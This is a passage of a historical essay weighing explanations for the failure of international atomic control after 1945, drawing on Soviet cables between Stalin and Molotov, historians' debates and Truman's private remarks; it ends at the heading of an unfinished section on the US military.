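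Blackett's reputation as a defender of the Soviet position is fair, but his conclusion fits the view that the situation caused the failure. He wrote that both powers had, for sound reasons, "put forward proposals appropriate to their own interests", and that the gap between their strategic positions made those proposals incompatible. He proposed adopting the Soviet plan first and adding parts of the American one as the Soviet Union caught up. This roughly predicts that control becomes possible between equals. Later history gives that prediction some support, since the first agreement to limit nuclear missiles came in 1972, when the two sides were nearly equal. But by then they had thousands of warheads, and the agreement abolished none of them.

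Fowler, an American physicist, rejected Blackett's claim that the bomb's effect was limited, but he blamed both American and Russian stubbornness for the stalemate. He thought Baruch made a fundamental error by announcing in his first speech that the United States would accept no essential change to its plan.

Criticism of Washington grew as American archives opened. Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb* traces the parallel argument over Hiroshima. Gar Alperovitz used newly opened papers in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) to argue that Truman had bombed Japan mainly to impress the Soviet Union, and unease about Vietnam helped the book find an audience. More sources became available in the 1970s, including records of what Truman's advisers had said in private. Most scholars came to reject Alperovitz's main claim, but they accepted his point that American leaders had hoped the bomb would win concessions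 from Moscow. That point also matters to the history of international control, because a government that values a weapon as leverage has a reason to keep it.

Although Barton Bernstein was a prominent critic of American Cold War policy, he concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was prepared to take the risks the other required for international control. Walker finds a similar balance in Bernstein's 1975 article on Hiroshima, which argued that American use of the bomb in diplomacy had intensified the Cold War but had not by itself caused it.

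Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) put more weight on the American side. The title is a phrase some policymakers used for the bomb. Herken argues that these policymakers, who wanted an absolute advantage over the Soviet Union in negotiations, were deluded, and that the policy failed utterly in the Berlin crisis of 1948. Larry Gerber's *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982) continued the criticism, treating the plan as part of a wider American effort to shape the post-war order.

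Herken's argument suggests that officials would have offered better terms if they had known that the American monopoly would bring them little and end in 1949. That is plausible, but better terms would have removed only the American obstacle to an agreement. Better information might also have led to a much worse outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could have rallied support for a preventive war.

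### What the Soviet archives added

Until the 1990s, Western historians had to guess Stalin's intentions from his speeches and actions. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov's *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996) drew on Soviet sources. Zaidi and Dafoe cite both books for the conclusion that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. In a later Wilson Center study of Stalin's cables about the UN talks, Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable.

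This work strengthened the case that Moscow would have refused any real control, but it did not refute Washington's critics. Some of the shift in opinion also probably reflects which archives were open. Historians became more critical of the United States when American papers opened, and of the Soviet Union when Soviet papers opened. Internal papers record motives that governments hide in public, so a government is likely to look worse when historians have just read its files.

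### The bomb itself as the cause

The historian Herbert Butterfield expected writing about the Cold War to move from melodrama to tragedy. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he thought later generations would be "a little more sorry for both parties". Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko come close to this tragic view in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). Bischof (2010), in *The Nuclear Age*, considers their use of both American and Soviet archives their major contribution.

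Their central argument is that the bomb was so dangerous that only total cooperation could protect anyone, and no two countries were less ready for that. Skorobogatov, in a review of the book also titled *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, explains that both countries would have had to submit to an international body that could seize their bombs, monitor their operations and intervene in their internal affairs, much as a world state would. If this is right, different leaders, terms or dates would not have helped as long as the bomb existed and the two rivals remained sovereign.

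Another review, Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), reports that in Craig and Radchenko's view neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. This is a very strong assumption, because a government that weighs gains and losses by their probability would refuse an agreement at those odds only if the loss from being cheated were more than 99 times the gain from an honest agreement. The gain here was avoiding a nuclear arms race that could itself have destroyed both countries. Leaders may well have felt that way in 1946, but the existence of the bomb did not make that attitude inevitable.

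The claim that half measures protect nobody is also doubtful. The superpowers later signed many partial agreements, including limits on tests and missiles. In 1946 neither side proposed a similarly modest step, such as a cap on each great power's bombs.

Craig and Radchenko also offer a more political explanation. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring. The news broke in early 1946 and, they argue, made sharing atomic secrets with Moscow politically ruinous for Truman. They suspect J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, of leaking it to block international control, and they see Baruch's appointment as Truman's way of burying the idea. They write that the plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept. Opinion had changed since 1972, when the preface to Wu's study for the US Congress called the plan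 "an early, serious attempt".

Carew (2009), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, objects to how much of this is speculation. He says nobody has made clear how Baruch got the job, and Truman's biographer Robert Donovan thought the appointment was meant to win over the public and senior Republicans. Carew is right that the charges against Hoover and Truman rest on inference, but he goes too far in distrusting counterfactual reasoning in general, which Donovan's explanation also relies on.

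The two explanations also do not fit together easily. If the bomb alone ruled out agreement, the spy scandal could not have destroyed a policy that might have worked, and it changed only the tone of the failure. Reviewers have resolved this differently. Bischof values the book most for linking espionage to American domestic politics, whereas Times Higher Education reports that the bomb was the most important factor.

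### A chance that the governments lost

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, makes the best-known case for a missed opportunity. He places the opportunity in the autumn of 1945, when Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, and Acheson wanted Truman to approach Moscow directly. Truman went to the UN instead, where Chace thinks the idea of an atomic partnership was "probably destined to fail". In his account, Baruch only added the final barrier. Chace can therefore agree with almost everything other historians say about 1946 and still believe that a chance was lost in 1945.

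Chace's argument is weakest on the Soviet side. He accepts that Stalin was determined to have a bomb as long as the United States had one, but argues that this "does not mean that his views could not have been changed". His claim about a milder Cold War begins "Had the Russians responded", which assumes the point in dispute, and he offers no evidence from Moscow that they would have. Times Higher Education's reviewer objects that "there were no Henry Stimsons in Moscow".

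The two camps even disagree about Roosevelt. Chace thinks that if Roosevelt had lived, he might well have made an early approach to Stalin. Craig and Radchenko argue that Roosevelt himself meant to use the bomb as leverage. Stalin's rejection of Baruch's terms does not disprove Chace's view, because nobody made Stalin the offer Chace has in mind.

Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) addresses the American side of this argument. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports Wellerstein's finding that Truman detested nuclear weapons and believed after the war that neither an arms race nor a Cold War was inevitable. It also lists Baruch's appointment among Truman's missteps, which is hard to reconcile with Craig and Radchenko's view that the plan was deliberately buried. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* highlights Wellerstein's point that Truman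 often made small decisions that led, through bureaucratic momentum and political pressure, to results he had not wanted. These findings make the American position look less fixed than Herken's critics of Washington might expect, but they do not mean that agreement was within reach, since a sincere president with little room to act could have failed just as surely as a cynical one.

The explanations give different answers when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

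| Explanation | Better American offer in 1946 | Direct approach to Stalin in 1945 | Soviet leader other than Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow would refuse any real control | No agreement | No agreement | Agreement possible |
| American terms made refusal certain | Agreement possible | Agreement possible on the right terms | Not needed |
| The situation ruled agreement out | No agreement | No agreement | No agreement |
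| The governments lost a real chance | Probably too late | Agreement possible | Not needed |

### Several causes, or one counted several times?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. They draw those causes from most of the schools above. Any staged agreement gives one side an advantage at some point. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal danger to the Soviets. Many American officials did not want to give up the bomb, and Stalin did not want international control. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and American policymaking was confused.

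Clearer policymaking would therefore probably not have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required a very different world, such as one in which the Soviet Union accepted junior status, the two powers had equal forces, or their leaders feared an arms race far more. They also list a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, though control by force hardly counts as an agreement.

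The verdict is correct only if at least two of the causes were each enough to prevent agreement. Muddled government and superpower hostility clearly were not, since muddled governments often sign treaties and the superpowers signed several while they were bitter enemies. The serious candidates are Stalin's refusal to give up his bomb programme or open his country, the American refusal to disarm first, and the lack of any inspection system that both sides could accept.

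If these three were independent, the verdict is sound, because Stalin would have kept the inspectors out even if Truman had been persuaded to scrap his bombs at once.

But Zaidi and Dafoe write that the factors "were interrelated", and that the strategic obstacles tended to produce the confusion and the lack of support. In that case, they have counted some problems more than once. American officials held on to the bomb partly because they could not see what the Soviet Union was doing. Moscow had reason to keep inspectors out because they might find targets for American bombs. These obstacles could have been overcome together, since removing the bombs would have made inspection less dangerous for the Soviet Union, and inspection would have given the United States less need for the bombs.

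So the verdict is convincing about changes that leave the link between the two refusals alone, such as a more tactful negotiator or softer wording on the veto. It is less convincing about Stimson's proposal, which addressed the link itself. Chace quotes Stimson's advice to Truman that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". But if Truman had disarmed and Stalin had not opened up, or the other way round, the side that moved first would have borne the whole risk. That risk can keep two linked refusals in place about as firmly as two separate ones.

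Whether an agreement was possible therefore depends largely on why Stalin wanted the bomb. If he wanted it because the Americans had it, as Chace believes, he might have accepted international control once their monopoly ended. If he would have wanted it anyway, as something a great power must have, his refusal was enough to prevent an agreement whatever Washington did. He launched his crash programme after Hiroshima but before any American offer, which fits both explanations.

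## Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Stalin would have accepted some plans for atomic control, because his own diplomats proposed several between 1946 and 1948. The important question is whether he would have accepted one that stopped him from building a bomb. There is strong evidence that he would have rejected such a plan on the terms offered in 1946, but weaker evidence that he would have rejected it on terms that nobody offered him.

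### The bomb programme

Stalin's spies told him a great deal about the bomb before Hiroshima, but he did surprisingly little with the information. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on a secret British report that concluded 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says Moscow ignored the report because the German army was driving towards the city and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Even so, the whole Soviet project employed about a thousand people in early 1945, by Holloway's estimate, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more.

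Stalin also had advance notice of the first American test. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's research, concludes that Stalin, Beria and Molotov still failed to see how much the bomb would soon matter in international politics. According to the same summary, Fuchs reported the plan to use the bomb against Japan, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan.

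The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to sign a decree two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, that set up a special committee to build a bomb and an agency to run the plants. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director. On 25 January 1946, the day after the UN General Assembly created the UNAEC, Kurchatov spent an hour in the Kremlin with Stalin, Molotov and Beria. His notes, which the Cold War International History Project (1994) published in translation, record that Stalin asked for work "on a Russian scale" and told him not to look for the cheapest methods.

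The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated European Russia, so the atomic programme was a huge commitment. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it in some way. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany.

The Soviet programme lacked uranium more than anything else. In August 1945 its managers did not know where they would get it. Soviet scientists searching Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors located large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

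This made the American plans particularly unattractive to Stalin. They offered scientific information, much of which his spies had already supplied, and in return the Atomic Development Authority would have taken over the uranium mines. He also knew from intelligence reports that the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. At the end of the war they had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to join the Soviet zone. He could easily have seen an international body with a Western majority and a claim to all the world's uranium as another way to keep it from him.

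Kurchatov's first schedule called for bombs in 1947. Beria later had to tell Stalin that the scientists could not meet it, but for at least part of the UN talks Stalin may have expected a bomb within a year or so. In that case he had good reason to wait, since the Soviet Union would get better terms once it had a bomb.

### What Stalin thought the bomb could do

Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon, because it was demobilising and he thought nobody wanted another war. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. According to Holloway, his priorities were to get his own bomb as quickly as possible and, until then, to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its monopoly by showing that he would not be intimidated.

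Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will*, found the same attitude in Stalin's correspondence of September 1945. He responded to the American monopoly by taking a harder line on Romania and Bulgaria, because he thought toughness was the best way to devalue the bomb. This weakened the American position at the UN. Washington was offering to give up a weapon that Stalin did not regard as an immediate danger, and he had a reason not to look eager for a deal even if he wanted one.

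Stalin expected Germany and Japan to recover, the capitalist powers to fall out with one another, and the Soviet Union to be at war again in twenty or thirty years. He invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines for that reason. An American promise to disarm would not have reassured him, because he was partly worried about other countries.

There is also evidence that Stalin wanted the bomb because the Americans had it. Holloway sums up the Soviet attitude as "They have this, we must have this." Stalin had known for years that a bomb was probably feasible, but he made it his top priority only after the Americans used one. Similarly, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until Truman announced an American project at the start of 1950. Stalin signed the necessary decrees within a month.

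That does not show that Stalin would have stopped if the Americans had given up their bombs. American disarmament could not have restored the situation of early 1945, when the bomb was unproven and might never have mattered. After Hiroshima everyone knew it worked, and the Americans would still have known how to make it after scrapping every one they had.

### Foreign inspectors

In a later survey of disarmament proposals, Time summarised the Soviet objection to Baruch's inspectors as a claim that inspection was incompatible with national security. Part of this was a reasonable fear, which Blackett had explained, that inspection would reveal bombing targets, but Soviet secrecy extended well beyond targets.

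In April 1946, a month after Acheson had submitted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, reported "absolutely no Soviet reaction" to it (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). As far as the embassy knew, nobody in the Soviet Union had published the report, described it to the public or even acknowledged that it existed. Soviet officials and citizens rarely dared to mention atomic energy to a foreigner. Under the American plan, foreign engineers would have lived among them and run Soviet reactors.

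The programme was secretive even towards its own staff. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists that some of his best ideas came from spies, so they credited him with remarkable intuition. Beria had a representative at each atomic plant who watched the director. Resident foreigners would have threatened this system even if they never gave the US Air Force information about targets.

Stalin's dislike of disclosure also appears in private messages about conventional weapons. In the autumn of 1946 a General Assembly committee decided that UN members should report by 1 January 1947 on the troops inside their own countries. Molotov wanted to overturn this with an amendment postponing all such reports until the Security Council considered arms reduction. Stalin did not object to the amendment's purpose, but he advised against trying it because he thought it was "too transparent" and would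 fail.

Bischof, reviewing Craig and Radchenko, concludes that the Soviets did not want inspections, "not now and not later in the Cold War". That fits the 1940s well but is too sweeping for the whole Cold War, because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection of missile bases in a 1987 treaty.

### The cables of autumn 1946

Stalin spent the autumn of 1946 on holiday at Sochi while Molotov represented him at the UN in New York. The two communicated by coded telegram, Stalin under the cover name Druzhkov. Holloway presented a collection of these cables in a Wilson Center study. They are the closest thing to a record of how Stalin directed the talks, and some of them are evidence against the view that he rejected international control outright.

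On 12 October Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and Beria. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and urged a more active policy. He argued that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification and control.

Molotov did not take this up at first. On 27 October he sent Stalin a draft proposal to the General Assembly in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946). The four-point draft called for general arms reduction, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as the first task, but did not mention control. Stalin approved it. The next day he told the head of the United Press, an American news agency, that "strict international control was necessary". Holloway suspects that Skobeltsyn's letter prompted the remark.

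Molotov presented the four points on 29 October in a speech attacking the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He also warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else." American delegates and newspapers replied that his proposal did not provide for control. On 7 November, in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), Molotov told Stalin that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan for this, and asked to add a fifth point. It called for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies for both arms reduction and the atomic ban. He said that if the Assembly adopted the point, Moscow would have to make more specific proposals.

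Stalin agreed two days later, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946). He asked only that Molotov keep the two kinds of control separate. He wrote that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of ordinary arms should stop once countries had made their reductions, because after that it was "not to our advantage".

This cable is the best evidence in the collection that Stalin was open to a deal. He was writing in secret to a close subordinate and had no audience to impress, yet he accepted permanent control of atomic energy in principle. But he did not say what inspectors could see, where they could go or who would punish a violator. Accepting the principle also required little of him in 1946, when only the Americans had bombs to give up. The rest of the cable is about presentation. Stalin suggested attaching the American proposal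 on control to the Soviet one, so that the whole could pass as "a Russian-American proposal". He also wanted Soviet speakers to stress that Moscow had never misused the veto, and to keep the instructions on using the veto internal.

Molotov was just as attentive to appearances. On 25 November he sent Stalin a version of the fifth point with two control commissions, a temporary one for ordinary arms and a permanent one for the atomic ban (*Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Cde. Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946)). In the same cable he recommended deleting the words that showed the first commission was temporary, since critics could use them. He could bring up the time limit later, in the Security Council. Stalin agreed.

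On 30 November the United States submitted its own draft resolution on arms reduction. In *Cable Nos. 512-515, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), Molotov advised accepting it as a basis. He wanted to strengthen the passage on atomic weapons by asking the Security Council to speed up its work on a treaty banning them. He also wanted to add the two control commissions but was willing to drop them "as a last resort".

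In the same message, Molotov discussed the American position on the veto, as explained by a New York newspaper. Each great power could use the veto while governments were drafting an arms treaty, but once they had signed, nobody could use it to escape what they had promised. Molotov told Stalin that this was acceptable because Moscow could refuse to sign a treaty it disliked, so it would be bound only by articles it had approved. He evidently doubted that a treaty would come about, because he added "if such a convention becomes a fact at all".

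On 3 December, in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), Stalin accepted the American draft as a basis and told Molotov to fight for the atomic passage. He disliked the reference to treaties, because countries could delay reductions by saying they had not yet agreed on a treaty. He would have preferred a Security Council resolution but let Molotov give way on this.

The next day Molotov told the Assembly's political committee that the veto would not apply to control and inspection of arms limits. *Russia Makes Concession on Disarmament*, a newspaper story in Papers Past, treats this as a change of position. The concession seemed to disappear within days. On 8 December the Australian Delegation, United Nations cabled home that Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, appeared to have instructions to make no concessions, and kept repeating that the control commissions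 would work under rules drawn up by the Security Council. But the concession was real, though smaller than newspapers reported. Molotov's private cable suggests that Vyshinsky was not retreating from it, because Moscow had always meant to keep its veto over the rules and give it up only over their daily application.

On 14 December the committee unanimously adopted a resolution with most of Molotov's wording. On 25 December Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor, in Moscow, and Beria came to watch. On 30 December the UNAEC adopted its report, which included Baruch's principles.

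The reactor was experimental and too small to supply a weapons programme, but it showed that Soviet engineers could go on to build the large plutonium reactors they needed. It also showed that the programme did not slow down while the diplomats talked. Kurchatov had not timed its start-up to coincide with the vote, and it does not explain why Gromyko abstained, since he had been making the same objections for months. Molotov had attended the Kremlin meeting with Kurchatov in January, but his November cables about control commissions do not mention the Soviet plants that such commissions would have inspected.

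### Why Holloway reads the cables as competition

Holloway thinks Stalin followed the talks closely because, while his scientists worked on the bomb, he wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically by having one first. A flat refusal to discuss control would have given the United States that gain, so it made sense for him to attack the Baruch Plan while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable.

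The order of events supports Holloway. Skobeltsyn asked for a better position because the existing one looked bad, and Molotov added control after American newspapers criticised its absence. Neither is on record arguing that control would make the Soviet Union safer. The two leaders then spent more effort on the proposal's appearance than on how inspection would work.

Craig and Radchenko describe an earlier case of the same behaviour. According to Bischof, they found that Stalin had listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate Soviet diplomat, and made concessions on international control. Stalin wanted a "semblance of cooperation" through the UN, where he could veto anything he disliked. This would explain why the Soviets so readily accepted Byrnes's proposal for a UN commission in December 1945, provided it answered to the Security Council.

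Still, governments that badly want a treaty also worry about headlines and try to get the credit, so concern for appearances does not rule out interest in a deal. A better test is whether a government privately works out what it could give up.

Molotov told Stalin which amendments to the December resolution mattered, which he could drop, and on what terms he would vote yes. Both men wanted the resolution to pass, and it did. No similar document has come to light for a treaty on atomic control, which would have required Soviet planners to decide which plants to declare and what to accept in return for closing them. The archives are incomplete, so the absence of one is not conclusive, but it is stronger evidence for Holloway's reading than anything Molotov said in public.

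### How far the Soviet offers moved

The Soviet position continued to shift after the December 1946 vote. On 11 June 1947 Gromyko gave the UNAEC the specific proposals that Molotov had foreseen. An international commission would regularly inspect the mines and plants that handled atomic materials, check their accounts, and carry out special investigations of suspected violations. Nations would continue to own everything, and the commission would send its recommendations to governments and the Security Council.

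This differed greatly from the four points of October 1946. Later that year the Soviet Union complained to the General Assembly that it had offered basic rules for international control and the United States had led the opposition to them. Supporters of the Soviet case added that Washington had demanded inspection until Moscow accepted it, then decided it was not enough.

That charge was unfair. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rejected the inspection of nationally owned plants as inadequate in March 1946, fifteen months before Gromyko offered it. The special investigations were also weaker than they sound, because inspectors who visited only declared plants would seldom have found grounds for suspecting an undeclared one, and the most important Soviet plants were secret.

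| Date | What Moscow offered in public | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Arms reduction, beginning with an atomic ban | Any control |
| November–December 1946 | Permanent atomic control under the Security Council, with no veto over daily inspection | Rules for inspection; punishment without a veto |
| June 1947 | Regular inspection of declared mines and plants, and special investigations | Free search for undeclared plants; international ownership |
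| Autumn 1948 | Treaties on the ban and on control to take effect together | The same |

Each of these moves answered a criticism that the Western delegations had been making in public. A government that wanted only to win the argument would have made them, but so would a cautious negotiator who conceded the easy points first and saved the hard ones for the end.

The 1948 debate over quotas is more informative because it shows how Moscow privately judged a different kind of compromise. International ownership of mines and plants was one of the main points in dispute. Some delegates to the General Assembly thought the UN could avoid such ownership by giving each country a fixed share of the world's raw materials and atomic fuel. The Indian delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, also opposed international ownership of the raw materials, and argued that full and free inspection with control of production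 would be safe enough. If ownership had been Stalin's chief objection, these proposals should have interested him.

The Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), marked "approved" by hand, contains the Soviet delegation's secret instructions on quotas. The delegation was to discuss quotas without agreeing to them, find out what the other powers thought, and keep insisting that a ban on atomic weapons came first. The document warns that quotas would give the "Anglo-Americans" an excuse to demand an international control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool" against the Soviet Union. It also rejects as mistaken the idea that quotas could help Moscow fight international ownership, which suggests that someone on the Soviet side had proposed this.

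So Moscow turned down a compromise that differed from Baruch's plan, partly because it feared control itself. This makes it more likely that it would have refused any plan. But someone had added a qualification to the draft by hand: the control body would become a Western tool "in the absence of a prohibition of atomic weapons", while the Americans and British had large numbers of bombs. (Britain had none until 1952.) Taken literally, this means that the Soviet objection might have lapsed once a ban was in force. It also shows that Soviet officials told one another, as well as the UN, that a ban had to come first.

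The instructions set no fallback position and contained no indication of what Moscow might accept. The delegation was to learn the other side's terms and report them.

### Does refusing these terms mean refusing all terms?

Stalin's crash programme is only weak evidence that he would have rejected any plan. In August 1945 nobody had offered him anything, and a leader willing to bargain would still have started a programme in case the bargaining failed. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that such a leader would order one, and that a leader set on having the bomb was certain to. Someone who first thought the two equally likely would, on learning of the order, raise the probability of the second only from 50 to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. The United States also continued to make bombs during the talks, and few people take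 that alone as proof that it would never have stopped.

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, which shows that a government can reverse a weapons programme. But it did so as the threats on its borders were receding and a new president was preparing to end white rule, so the case gives little reason to think Stalin would have reversed his programme.

Stalin's refusal of Baruch's terms is also limited evidence that he would have refused any plan. Those terms combined foreign ownership, free inspection, punishment without a veto, and a period in which the Soviet Union would be open to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Any one of these could have led him to reject the package. Nobody offered him a plan in which the Americans scrapped their bombs first and inspectors with full powers to search came afterwards. His diplomats asked for the Americans to disarm first,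 but never clearly promised to accept such inspections in return.

About forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have refused to abandon "the creation of his own atomic bomb", according to a book by Gromyko's son that Holloway quotes. Few people were better placed to judge, since Gromyko had conducted the negotiations. But he was recalling events long past, and he had not set the policy he carried out. Holloway also warned in 1994 that Gromyko's published memoirs "must be treated with caution".

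In his next sentence, which also tends to get too little attention, Gromyko said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This makes Stalin's refusal partly a response to what he expected from the Americans. Gromyko may have meant that Stalin would have built the bomb in any case, or that he would have built it because he was sure Truman would keep his. On the second reading, a believable American offer to disarm might have made a difference.

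The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but its position on control stayed essentially the same until Stalin died in March 1953. If he had been refusing only because he was behind, his terms should have improved after he got the bomb. The first big change came in May 1955, when his successors proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of a surprise attack.

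This is evidence against the idea that Stalin was secretly willing to make a deal, but two things weaken it. Stalin never caught up with the United States, which had about 1,000 atomic bombs by 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. He also died at almost the same time as the hydrogen bomb arrived, and Holloway finds it hard to separate the effects of the two events. The new leaders may have been more flexible because they were not Stalin, or because they had seen what the new weapon could do.

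Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that openness about the bomb would lead to cooperation with Moscow, and ended it doubting that Stalin would ever have thought that way. His doubt seems justified for any plan that would have kept the Soviet Union from having a bomb while leaving the Americans able to rebuild theirs, as every plan in 1946 would have done. It is likely, but not certain, that Stalin would also have refused a plan under which the Americans disarmed first. He might have signed such a plan and kept a secret programme going, which would have been the best outcome for him and the worst for everyone else.

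### Gaps in the archives

The cables exist only because Stalin was on holiday. As Pechatnov points out, Stalin and his colleagues normally settled such matters by talking in the Kremlin and did not write them down. The cable of 27 October refers to an earlier conversation between Molotov and Stalin about the veto, the bomb and arms reduction. They probably settled more in that conversation than in the cables. Stalin was usually in Moscow when his government was preparing its later offers, so his reasons for allowing inspection of declared plants in June 1947 may never have been written down.

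Scholars have also received the Soviet documents piecemeal. When Holloway published *Stalin and the Bomb* in 1994, the Presidential Archive in Moscow, which held the most important papers on Stalin's foreign policy, was closed to foreign researchers. He warned that single documents taken out of their files can mislead, because researchers cannot see the rest of the file. Russia has since released a great deal about the bomb programme, and Holloway said in 2018 that this material would change some details of his book but not the basic story. It covers reactors and uranium much more fully than it covers Stalin's views on international control.

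In November 1946 Truman directly asked for Stalin's own view on the control of atomic energy, but the collection that Holloway presented contains no reply, though it includes Stalin's replies to Molotov from the same weeks. Ambassador Smith, just back from Washington, asked on 18 November to meet Stalin. Vladimir Dekanozov, a deputy foreign minister, passed on the request in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (1946). Smith wanted to report two conversations with Truman about atomic control and then send Truman Stalin's view. He said the president attached great importance to the subject.

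## Would the United States have given up its bombs?

Gromyko recalled that Stalin was certain Truman would never give up atomic weapons. American records partly support this view. The United States would probably have scrapped its bombs at the end of a process lasting five years or more, provided it was satisfied at every stage, but nobody with real influence over the decision was willing to scrap them sooner. Truman, the military, Congress and the public had different reasons for this. Some of those reasons depended on forecasts of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, and the most influential forecast was wrong by more than ten years.

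### Truman

In July 1946, a few weeks after the Gromyko proposal, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, uses the line to explain why Truman could not accept that proposal, which did not provide for inspection.

Truman's letter set a condition for disarming, so it was not a flat refusal. But he did not explain what would make him sure. His military advisers had already concluded that no inspection system could be completely reliable, and a president who accepted that conclusion could have remained unsure indefinitely.

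In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) argues that Truman detested atomic weapons, associated them with the slaughter of civilians, and hoped the world might outlaw them in his lifetime, but that politics at home and abroad kept him from doing much about it.

The evidence for Truman's feelings is good. Wellerstein relies mainly on notes made at the time, and Lauder thinks he is right to prefer these to memoirs, which tend to supply a clear rationale after the fact. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman (1945) wrote in his journal that "we have discovered the most terrible bomb in the history of the world." On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his Secretary of Commerce, he did not like killing "all those kids" (quoted in The President and the Bomb, *Groves to Marshall on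 third atomic bomb (with reply)*).

The best source for later years is the diary of David Lilienthal, who by then chaired the civilian US Atomic Energy Commission. Wellerstein (2025), in an extract from his book, uses the diary to reconstruct a meeting on 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to hand the bombs to the armed forces. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had turned Forrestal down.

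Lilienthal was Forrestal's opponent in this dispute, so he had a motive to write down every remark that helped his side. Truman's decision is harder to discount because he made it in the middle of a crisis, against the unanimous advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

Most of these remarks, however, are about using the bomb. Truman seems to have dreaded using it and still refused to be without it. When Lilienthal's commission reported on new bomb tests in May 1948, Truman told him to work hard on the peaceful uses, but added that "until we are sure about peace, there's nothing else to do." That is close to the condition he had given Baruch two years earlier. In September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order another atomic attack, but that he would if necessary.

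Neither Lauder nor Ross disputes that Truman hoped to see the weapons outlawed, though Ross finds the book's chapters on 1945 to 1950, the years of the UN talks, brisker than the rest. Lauder points out that Truman also began the great expansion in the number and power of American weapons. Lauder faults Wellerstein for leaving out a well-known article that he thinks would have helped him, in which the political scientist Warner Schilling argued that Truman preferred minimal decisions that kept his options open. If Schilling was right, Truman would probably have put off scrapping the bombs for as long as a treaty allowed, because that decision would have closed off the most options.

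Historians also disagree about how long Truman kept hoping for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. Yet in November Truman was still asking for Stalin's own view through Ambassador Smith. He may have had some hope left, or he may have wanted to be able to show that he had tried.

### Why the military wanted to keep the bomb

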